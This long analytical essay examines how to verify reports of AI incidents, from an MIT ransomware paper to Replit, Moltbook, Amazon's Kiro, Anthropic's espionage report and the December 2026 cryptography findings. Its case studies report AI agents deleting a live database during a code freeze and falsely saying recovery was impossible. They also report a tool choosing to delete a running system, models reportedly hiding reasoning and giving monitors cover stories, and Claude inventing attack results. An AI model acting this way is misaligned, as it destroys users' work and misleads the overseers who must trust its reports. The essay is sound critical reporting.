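The paper also presents 2,811 as all the ransomware attacks on record, but that number exactly equals the 2024 attacks by ten groups listed in a later table. The 80.83% is therefore the share of attacks by ten selected groups that came from eight of them. It doesn't measure how much of the world's ransomware involves AI, even if the paper classified all eight correctly. The later table's heading describes all ten groups as "AI associated", which would make the share 100%.

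The claim is also stronger in the executive summary than in the body of the paper. The body reports that 80.83% of attacks came from groups that used AI, but the summary reads, "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks."

### The objections

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks ransomware groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Beaumont objected that the paper claimed, without evidence, that nearly every major group used AI, and said this was untrue of many groups Beaumont monitored. The paper also claimed that the REvil group used AI to set its ransom demands. Beaumont replied that none of the cited sources said so and that REvil was operating before the boom in generative AI.

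Marcus Hutchins, another malware researcher, focused on the method. As he read it, a group counted as using AI if it was known to use AI "for anything in any capacity", and the authors never explained how they knew. Hutchins had personally tracked many of the groups and was confident they did not use AI.

Hutchins also pointed out that several groups in the paper had disappeared before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model came out. This damages the paper's credibility but doesn't affect the 80.83% figure, because all eight groups in that count were active in 2024. The defunct names appear in a separate section on what AI-powered ransomware can supposedly do, which also includes Emotet, a malware network that authorities had dismantled years earlier. Elsewhere the paper gives WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

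The critics' strongest point is that the authors had no evidence for the number. Proving that a group never used AI is harder, because the group holds the evidence. Beaumont, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, writes that companies that respond to attacks mostly trace them to stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This shows that the attacks didn't need AI, but some of the attackers may still have used it to save time.

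### Seven months without a correction

Anyone could have spotted the paper's main fault, without specialist knowledge, by adding up the eight groups' attacks or searching the government advisories for the word "AI." But the 80% figure circulated for months. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, the research program that published the paper, wrote in *Newsletter #59* (2025) that the authors "were able to determine" that AI now powered 80% of ransomware attacks. TechRadar repeated the claim in the headline *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*. On September 11, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, told readers of a security news site that the statistic "isn't theoretical."

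MIT took the paper offline almost immediately after well-known critics challenged it at the end of October. Gooding described the dispute on October 30 and added a note about the removal the next day, nearly seven months after the paper's date. MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a notice that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews." The school also removed references to the working paper from its own article about the research, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, according to an editor's note there.

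Michael Siegel, one of the authors, told reporters that a new version would come "as fast as possible." He said the main points were that criminals' use of AI was increasing, that researchers should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. The paper's title made a much stronger claim, implying that the researchers had already measured it. No revised version appears to have followed. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025), for the last quarter of that year, describes other work by Siegel and Zeijlemaker on AI and cyber risk but doesn't mention the paper, its withdrawal or a replacement.

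### Who gains from claims about AI threats

Safe Security sells software that uses AI to estimate a company's cyber risk. The working paper advised companies to use AI to manage cyber risk, and Gooding found that it cited Safe Security's marketing material. Companies pay to belong to the MIT program and collaborate on its papers. Techzine reports that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on one of the company's boards. The paper's cover names the two authors' employer, so readers could see the connection, but MIT's name suggested an independent review that working papers don't normally receive.

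Nobody involved had a commercial reason to look for faults in a result that made AI defenses seem urgent. Their commercial interests don't prove that anyone knowingly published a false number.

Surveys can create a similar impression without any false statements. Gooding describes a survey, sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike, in which 38% of 1,100 security leaders named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. Their concern is not evidence of attacks. Someone who has read that AI drives 80% of ransomware is likely to name it as a concern, and a later report can then cite that concern as a sign of the threat.

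Not all vendors exaggerate. SentinelOne sells protection against ransomware, but its *LLMs & Ransomware* concluded that language models were speeding up ransomware operations without transforming them. An employee of the security company Sophos also criticized the hype. Debunking attracts attention too. Beaumont's post about never having seen an AI ransomware incident drew more than 400 responses. Gooding writes for Socket, another security company.

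The skeptics were also describing the situation in 2025, which has since changed. In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it called "the first documented case of agentic ransomware", in which an AI agent ran an extortion attack on a real organization's database, according to Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER*. ESET had already claimed a "first", but Sysdig could use the word again because it added "agentic". The security company Expel responded on the day the news coverage appeared with *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), putting "first" in quotation marks itself. The attack doesn't support the 80% figure, which was for 2024.

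### An error without a race

The two-analyst game can explain why ESET published quickly, because a rival could have found the same files. But in the game, an analyst who has no rival and can verify easily should wait, so it can't explain the timing of the working paper. The attacks were months old, no other team is known to have been preparing the same statistic, and there was little to lose by checking for another month.

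The game leaves out the possibility that checking will undermine the claim. A careful count would probably have produced a small number or no number at all, and neither would have made a headline. When a surprising result brings more attention than an accurate one, and the author expects nobody to examine it closely, the author has a reason not to check even with unlimited time. Slowing publication, as a platform might do with war footage, would not remove that reason.

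The corrections also depended on what other people stood to gain. ESET updated its post eight days after the announcement because the NYU team had proof of authorship and wanted credit for its work. The criminal groups in the working paper had no reason to publicly deny using AI, so that correction had to wait until researchers with large followings happened to read the paper.

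## Reports from users and employees that a company must confirm

Outsiders could test both ransomware claims without a company's help. They can rarely check a customer's report that a product destroyed their data, or employees' accounts of events inside their company, on their own, because the company usually holds the records.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Jason Lemkin invests in startups and founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. Building software this way is called vibe coding. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he began posting about the experiment on X on July 13, his fourth day using the tool.

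On July 18 Lemkin wrote that Replit had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that the post had almost 2.5 million views. His evidence was screenshots of the agent's messages. According to SFist (2025), the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" in these messages and said it had "panicked."

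The screenshots were better evidence of the deletion than of its cause. A language model asked why it did something generates a plausible explanation, which may not match what happened. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so he couldn't restore the data by a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state). That claim was much easier to check, and LatestLY reproduces a post from the same day in which Lemkin wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

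In a public reply on July 20, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, the one a live app uses, and called this "unacceptable." He said Replit had backups, promised Lemkin a refund and announced that the company was separating production databases from development databases. Release notes from Replit (2025) show that by August 1 the company had made the two kinds of database easier to tell apart and given the agent access to Replit's documentation.

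That second change suggests a mundane reason for the false statement about the rollback. In its own account, SaaStr says the agent "lied", but also that the agent had no access to the documentation on backups. SaaStr reports losing 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, all later recovered.

Masad's reply confirmed the deletion, but not everything Lemkin said about it. SaaStr says the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin never posted his exact prompts, so readers can't check what he told the agent to do. It also noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described the rollback feature.

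The false part of the story, that the deletion was permanent, lasted longest. CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project Amid Data Wipe* said the agent had "irrevocably" deleted the user's work. California Insider wrote that Lemkin had no way to reverse the changes, in the same article that reported Masad's statement about backups. Lemkin had corrected this himself on the first day.

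Lemkin had an audience for his daily posts and gained from a dramatic one. He was also an angry customer and wrote that he would never trust Replit again. But he quickly announced that the data was recoverable, which someone who wanted only attention would have had little reason to do. Trying the rollback was the one important check he could make without Replit's help. SFist reports that he kept using the service and praised its "mega improvements".

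### What the Moltbook screenshots showed

On January 28, 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model act through its owner's accounts and programs. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and proposing a private language.

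Elon Musk called the launch of Moltbook the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI would surpass human intelligence, according to Huamani (2026) in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* points out that the screenshots he was quoting turned out to be fake.

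Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. According to his findings, quoted in 9to5Mac, two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed "a post that doesn't exist." Anyone could have searched the site for the post before sharing the screenshot, much as an analyst runs a reverse image search on a war video.

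Security researchers then found that people could easily pose as agents. Wiz, a cloud security company, reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that within minutes of browsing the site it found a key in the public code that opened the whole database. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Anyone could post as an agent by sending the site a simple web request, and Wiz proved that an outsider could also rewrite existing posts.

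Moltbook couldn't check whether a model or a person had written a post, so even its own records didn't show who wrote what. Only an agent's owner had the prompts. Jameson O'Reilly, a researcher who independently found the same flaw, says in The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* that authorship is "close to impossible to measure."

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate owners' involvement from the timing of their agents' posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. An owner who tells it to post immediately breaks the pattern. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours give a score of about 0.1, while gaps of 6 minutes, 12 minutes and 11.7 hours give a score well above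 1.

Li counted agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also looked for the first post on each of six viral themes, and none came from a clearly autonomous agent.

| Theme | Li's conclusion | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
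| Consciousness | Human origin | First poster's timing was irregular |
| Crustafarianism | Human origin | First poster's timing was irregular |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Human origin | First poster's timing was irregular |
| Hostility to humans | Human origin | Fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after the site shut down for 44 hours |
| Stories about "my human" | Suggested by the site | Moltbook's instructions to agents used similar wording |
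| Secret languages | Mixed | Declined only slightly after the shutdown |

These estimates are rough, since an agent may post irregularly because its owner's computer is sometimes off, and an owner can script an agent to post on schedule. Li relies on the shutdown to validate the method, but gives contradictory accounts of what followed. In one passage, human-influenced agents returned first because owners had to reconnect every agent by hand. In another, autonomous agents returned first because nobody had to reconnect them.

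There is therefore no reliable count of how many striking posts people wrote or prompted. None of the three screenshots Stewart traced was good evidence of agents acting on their own, and Li's results make a human origin plausible for most of the famous themes. The screenshots were also unrepresentative, since even before the shutdown fewer than one post in 200 expressed hostility to humans.

Some of the debunking was also overstated. Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026) reported in its headline that MIT Technology Review had found the viral posts to be "human-written, not AI." The magazine appears to have softened its wording later, since the passage Schneier quotes in *On Moltbook* (2026) refers only to "a lot of the viral comments." Complex's *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It* reported that a person named Peter Girnus claimed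 to have written the post that Karpathy shared. Nobody has verified the claim, and it conflicts with the evidence that app marketers were behind the post.

Models probably wrote much of the site. Platformer notes that the writer Scott Alexander connected his own agent, which produced posts similar to the others. Anthropic's Claude, which powered many of the agents, was already known to drift into discussing consciousness when it talked to copies of itself. Fortune (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the wish to speak privately: the models had learned from sites such as Reddit, where people often ask to move a conversation to private messages.

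The motives are clearer here than in Lemkin's case. The marketers wanted customers, and The Verge reports that Karpathy later complained of fake posts made to earn advertising revenue. X offered the same reward to accounts posting war footage. People who passed the screenshots on may simply have found them astonishing.

### Whether Kiro caused an Amazon outage

Lemkin had screenshots and could see that the database was empty, whereas the *Financial Times* had to rely on employees' accounts of an outage that Amazon had never publicly explained.

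In mid-December 2025, a system used by customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) gave the first public account of the cause on February 20. Four people familiar with the event said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the running system. Three employees said another Amazon tool, Q Developer, had played a part in an earlier outage.

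Amazon responded in the *Financial Times* article and then in statements to other outlets. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes the company as blaming "user error, not AI error". A spokesperson told Sherwood News that the cause was "misconfigured access controls" and that the December event had affected only Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their cloud spending. If that is right, the *Financial Times* headline was an exaggeration, because most of AWS kept running.

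The two explanations can still describe the same event. Suppose an engineer's account has permission to delete a live system, although it shouldn't. The engineer gives Kiro a task, which it carries out with the engineer's permissions. Kiro chooses to delete the system as the best way to complete the task, and nobody else has to approve the change. The outage then requires both the excessive permission, which Amazon emphasized, and the tool's choice, which employees emphasized.

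Amazon added that misconfigured access can cause trouble with any developer tool, whether or not it uses AI. That is true, but Kiro may still have made an outage more likely. An engineer with the same permission might never have considered deleting a live system to make a change. To judge this, outsiders would need to know what the engineer asked for, whether Kiro displayed its plan, whether the engineer approved it, and how often engineers make similar mistakes without AI. Amazon wrote an internal report on the outage but, according to TechRadar, never released it. The company said it had since introduced staff training and mandatory peer review, which would help under either explanation.

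In the Replit case, too, an agent with access to a live database ran a destructive command, but the company described it very differently. Masad accepted the blame on Replit's behalf, while Lemkin's company wondered whether it shared the fault, because it hadn't realized that the app's test and live versions used the same database. Masad could have called that a user error, and Amazon could have called its outage a failure of the tool, without changing any facts. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the explanation that protects the product. A newspaper will get more readers with a story about a rogue AI than with one about access settings.

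The facts of the earlier outage are also disputed. On the evening of February 20, AWS told Sherwood News that "these brief events" were the result of user error. The next day, Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) added the company's full statement, which calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false." The two statements could both be accurate if the earlier event hit a part of Amazon outside AWS, but the company hasn't published enough detail to show whether it did.

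Some of the employees may have had a grievance. According to the *Financial Times*, Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked whether they did, but some employees doubted that the tools were useful for most of their work. A developer who resents such a target has a reason to blame the tool, but may also know exactly what happened. The report was probably not rushed, since it appeared two months after the outage and included Amazon's response.

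### Employees' fears about unreleased models

Amazon and its employees at least agreed that an outage had occurred. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, 2026, reported a less definite claim. Citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, it said that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released.

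The sources are good evidence that more than a handful of people share the fear, but not of how common it is. Mills describes them as familiar with the internal debates and draws on people inside and outside the companies, but doesn't say how many are in each group. Even if all of them were employees, they would be a small part of two companies with thousands of staff, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter.

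The article's sources also said that the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The companies hold the test logs that could confirm or refute this. Insiders disagree on the separate question of whether the models are too dangerous to release. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

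Both companies replied in the article. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company disputed what the sources said about employees' views or gave any test results. Their replies don't confirm the sources' account, since a spokesperson can't know what every employee privately believes.

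Anthropic had already acknowledged part of the story, that it was keeping a stronger model to itself. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered a report in which the company disclosed that its staff were making heavy use of Model 2, an unreleased model with a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. But Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release, not as one it considered too dangerous. The employees who spoke to Axios three months later may also have had newer models in mind.

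Some insiders have given similar warnings under their own names. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher named Marks saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Marks said researchers still had no reliable way to make AI systems behave as intended, which is known as alignment. Mills quotes a post from the same month in which Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe." These statements make the anonymous accounts more believable but don't verify what any particular unreleased model did in a test.

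The story became more dramatic as it spread. Axios' page carried the headline "models too powerful to ever release", although the article reports that some insiders expect a solution. About five hours later, Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) relied on the Axios report but described employees who doubted the models' safety as "terrified".

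Many of the sources seem to have wanted to warn people, and several told Axios they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Some may also have had personal grievances, which readers can't assess when the sources are anonymous. Axios had an interest in being first and labeled the article a "scoop," but its reporter spoke to more than two dozen people and obtained replies from both companies before publishing. Waiting longer would probably have achieved little, because the records that would settle the matter are commercial secrets and may describe security weaknesses. Under the earlier calculation, a reporter in this position publishes with or without a rival.

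An outside evaluator with access to the models and the test logs could check the technical claims, and an anonymous survey of staff could show how many share the fear. Both would need the companies' cooperation.

### Publishing before the company answers

The best argument for publishing early is that some companies explain a failure only after the public knows about it. Amazon had an internal report on its December outage, yet the public learned of Kiro's possible role only when employees spoke to a newspaper. Masad's public reply to Lemkin began, "We saw Jason’s post." Lemkin might have recovered his data just as quickly by complaining privately, but that wouldn't have warned other customers whose agents had the same access to live databases.

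| Report | Delay before it became public | Company's public answer | Records released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | Very short; Lemkin was posting daily | Two days later | None beyond Masad's confirmation |
| Moltbook screenshots | Days or less | No reply to Reuters on February 2 or in the Associated Press story of February 6 | None deliberately; a security flaw exposed the database |
| Kiro outage | About two months | In the original article | None; internal report unpublished |
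| Fears at Anthropic and OpenAI | Unknown | In the original article | None |

The evidence that publicity changes what companies do is weaker than the evidence that it makes them comment publicly. Replit released its fixes within two weeks of Lemkin's post, but nobody knows how it would have responded to a private complaint. Amazon says it added its safeguards after the December incident, and it was already describing them when the *Financial Times* published its report.

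Private contact can also work quickly. Wiz first messaged Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on January 31. The site made its first repair 101 minutes later, and by 01:00 it had closed every hole that Wiz reported. Wiz published its findings on February 2, once the data was safe. According to the Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026), Schlicht did not immediately respond to a request for comment that day, though he had apparently responded to the researchers, who could prove that his site was leaking passwords.

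The argument for early publication doesn't justify the Moltbook screenshots. Nobody needed urgent help, and the people who shared them weren't trying to get an answer from a company. In at least one case, a search of the site would have revealed the problem. Marketers got free advertising, and Li reports that the price of a related cryptocurrency rose by 1,800% as people speculated that the agents were sentient. Anyone who bought it because of an invented conversation risked losing money.

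The excitement also focused attention on the fear that agents were inventing a secret language, while Moltbook was leaking 1.5 million access credentials, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained keys to other services. Someone deciding whether to connect an agent to the site needed to know about the leak first.

Even someone with good reason to publish quickly can separate what they saw from what the AI system told them. Lemkin could see that his records were gone, but his only evidence that they could not be recovered was the agent's claim, which news sites were still repeating after he had restored the records.

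## Reports that the AI developer publishes first

In the cases involving Replit, Moltbook, Amazon and the unreleased models, people outside the company's press office made a claim, and the company then decided how to respond. But when a developer finds an incident in its own logs, nobody else may know enough to ask about it. The developer can decide whether and when to publish and how much evidence to include, and the report may bring the developer attention.

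### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organizations' computers. It made this public two months later, on November 13. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

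The boldest claim was that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work, while people chose the targets and approved the most serious steps. Anthropic believed this was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention.

| Claim | Evidence in the report | Who else could check it |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 targets and a handful of intrusions | Types of target, but no names | The targets and the authorities Anthropic contacted |
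| A Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible | None | Possibly intelligence agencies |
| Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work | General remarks about the number and timing of requests | Nobody without the logs |
| Claude often exaggerated its results to the attackers | A short description | Nobody without the logs |

Security researchers complained that they couldn't test any of this. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without intelligence that others could verify. Reports of hacking campaigns usually list technical indicators, such as network addresses and digital fingerprints of files, which other organizations can look for in their own records, but Anthropic published none. It said the group relied mostly on common, freely available tools, so file fingerprints might not have helped much, but network addresses could have.

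Anthropic had good reasons to hold evidence back. Naming victims could harm them, and attackers can learn from published indicators how they were caught. Neither reason applies to the method behind the 80 to 90% figure, which the report doesn't explain. In two examples it gives, Claude worked for hours while the human operators spent only minutes reviewing and approving the results. Claude did roughly 95 to 97% of the work in these examples if measured by time, but 71% in one and 82% in the other if measured by the number of steps listed. Two examples are too few to check a figure for the whole campaign, but they show how much it depends on what Anthropic counted. The human tasks in the report also don't include building the software that directed Claude, which may have taken far longer than approving its work.

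Anthropic first wrote in its shorter announcement that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. Within a day, on November 14, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The original wording had exaggerated the speed hundreds of times over. Even the corrected rate shows only that nobody was typing each request by hand, because an ordinary script can also send several requests a second. Anthropic overstated this evidence in the full report, writing that the pace "proves the use of an autonomous model".

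Anthropic disclosed in the report that Claude sometimes invented data and claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. A company that wanted only to advertise its model's power could have left this out.

The reward for publishing first doesn't explain the timing well. Only Anthropic had the logs, and it spent ten days investigating, banning accounts and notifying targets, then waited several more weeks to publish. It doesn't seem to have hurried, even though it would have lost its claim to be first if another developer had reported a similar attack on its own models sooner.

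Later events have made the report more believable without confirming its details. Logan Graham of Anthropic was a witness at a congressional hearing on AI and cybersecurity in December 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2025). Lying to Congress is a crime, so testimony is more credible than a press release, but it's still the company's own account. The ransomware attack that Sysdig reported in July 2026 suggests that AI agents can run real intrusions, but it doesn't show how much Claude did in the one Anthropic reported.

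An outside auditor may have only until about September 2027 to find out. Anthropic keeps records of policy violations for up to two years, so the relevant logs could be gone by then unless the company makes an exception.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This was a research finding rather than an AI incident, because the models were doing what the researchers wanted and nobody is known to have been harmed. It is a useful example because government agencies could confirm the claim even though the companies withheld almost all the evidence and the public had no way to check it.

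The story had begun to leak in late November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, citing several reliable sources, wrote that he was "virtually certain" the two companies had "bombshells" relevant to code-breaking. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), Elon Musk and others spread the story, and it turned into a rumor that AI had found a much faster way to factor large numbers. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on factoring being hard. Neither company had commented by November 30.

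On that day Anthropic published a different result, a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography. Lattice cryptography is the mathematics behind post-quantum standards, which are meant to replace today's encryption and withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the company had first shown the work to outside cryptographers and the US government.

In its December 2 notice, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in use, but didn't identify them. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA added that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat."

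On December 3 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the new discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice paper and concerned algorithms already in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the discovery was new and "valid." The timing had made it easy to assume that the NSA was reacting to the lattice paper, and Shao (2026) mentioned both events in the headline *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems*.

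Two days later, the companies confirmed that the findings were theirs. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published the same statement, each putting its own name first. They had promptly told the US government about the findings and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

### Guessing which algorithms are weak

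While the companies and agencies gave few details, other people tried to work out what was affected. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) collected several early reactions, including a warning from Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, and an analysis by the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays what two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times*.

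| Who | What they said or implied was affected | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People repeating the November rumor | RSA, through faster factoring | Secondhand |
| Prince | "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" | A briefing |
| Valsorda | Probably 256-bit elliptic curves; RSA might be safe for now | Inference from the NSA's notice |
| *Financial Times* sources | Not RSA-2048 | Knowledge of the matter |
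| Whitehouse | Algorithms in use, which he wouldn't name | Information from the United States |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | "Some of the cryptography that protects the internet", but not the new US post-quantum standards | Their own research |

Elliptic-curve cryptography is also commonly used to secure websites and sign software, and Bitcoin relies on it. Prince's advice seems to conflict with the *Financial Times* report, but he may have been listing what organizations should replace rather than what the companies had broken. Valsorda's reading of the notice may be right, but Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA never says in its guidance that the methods it tells operators to remove have been broken or weakened. Those methods had never been approved for those networks.

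Investors reacted without knowing which algorithm was at risk. Bitcoin fell almost 14% on December 3, then recovered to about $54,300, still down more than 8% (The Korea Times, *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment*, 2026). By early December 5, Bitcoin was worth about half as much as on November 4 (Inquisitr, *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022*, 2026).

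The NSA's warning can't account for the whole drop, because these figures imply that Bitcoin had already fallen from about $82,000 to $59,000 before December 3, although the rumors may have contributed to that earlier fall. The National's *Bitcoin hits 34-month low after AI encryption call* (2026) mentions another possible cause, a recent $6.3 billion breach of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The price also doesn't show whether the weakness threatens Bitcoin. As bloomingbit notes, there was no public evidence that anyone could use the findings to work out the private keys that control wallets.

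### What the governments' confirmation is worth

On the morning of December 3, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Their advice to stay calm was reasonable given what was public, but a lack of public evidence meant little when the evidence was secret. Whitehouse's statement the same day was more informative because his agency had information that these experts lacked.

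But he didn't explain how anyone had established that the discovery was valid. His agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, and he referred questions about its origin to the NSA. The British prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). If nobody in Britain checked the mathematics independently, all these statements rest on one American assessment, and counting them separately would repeat the mistake behind Shahanaghi's copycat effect.

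The agencies, like the companies, had something to gain from a warning that people took seriously, though this doesn't make Whitehouse's confirmation false. Both agencies were already pressing organizations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, and Whitehouse used the discovery to argue that Britain's deadlines "aren't optional."

The companies' and agencies' actions are also evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the switch of their own systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. That is likely to be expensive and disruptive, so they probably believe the weaknesses matter. Britain kept its existing timetable, which requires the highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030. This fits Whitehouse's claim that there was no immediate threat.

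The reassurances differ. The American agencies denied an "immediate and widespread" threat, which doesn't rule out an immediate threat to a few targets. The companies said the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public", and Whitehouse said simply that there was no immediate threat. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that encryption wasn't about to collapse. That is probably right, but readers have to trust people who have seen the findings.

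A company can sometimes prove that it has broken a cryptographic system without revealing how. If it can forge digital signatures, for instance, outsiders can choose a message and ask it to produce a valid signature. But this test would reveal which system is weak, and that alone could help an attacker decide where to look. The test also wouldn't work for a weakness that makes an attack faster but still impractical. In that case, independent experts would have to examine the mathematics, which they could do under a confidentiality agreement.

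The companies could still make their account easier to check later by publishing a hash of each research report now. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the text. Once most systems had switched to safer cryptography, the companies could release the reports, and anyone could confirm that the text was the same. This form of staged disclosure would require a hash method that the new findings don't affect.

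The race to be first doesn't explain the companies' conduct well here either. Each had a rival with a similar discovery and could have tried to announce its own work first, but they published together and withheld the dates that would show who was first. The NSA's announcement and the rumors may have influenced the timing, and the government also had a say in it.

### An outside test of Claude Mythos Preview

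Keeping a model from the public because it is dangerous can also make it sound impressive. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Most outsiders couldn't test the model, but that June the research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, though the practical improvement in finding flaws was unclear.

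So the public evidence supported one part of the claim better than the other. A model's abilities are easier to review this way than a past incident, because evaluators can test the model on new tasks, while an investigator needs the original records to learn what happened in September 2025.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two findings that researchers had made with the same model. One weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other concerned a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, and the company published details of both. It also published the lattice paper, which it said had no practical consequences for today's security. In December, when the weaknesses did affect working systems, it withheld the details. This pattern supports the company's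 claim that it withheld them for security reasons, since a company hiding poor evidence would have no reason to withhold details only when working systems were affected.

### Warning or advertisement

OpenAI and Anthropic both had commercial reasons to want attention in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as preparing to go public while trying to persuade investors that their businesses were growing and governments that their models were acceptably safe. A report that a model can do the work of a team of hackers may impress investors, but it also gives governments a reason to restrict the model. Anthropic used its espionage report to argue that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defense and advised security teams to experiment with AI.

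Publishing also exposed Anthropic to criticism, because it had to admit that the attackers had misled Claude about the purpose of their work and that its safeguards caught them only after the campaign had begun. OpenAI similarly said in August 2026 that it could have reacted sooner to its models' intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A company that cared only about its image might have kept both incidents quiet, though victims or officials could have revealed them later.

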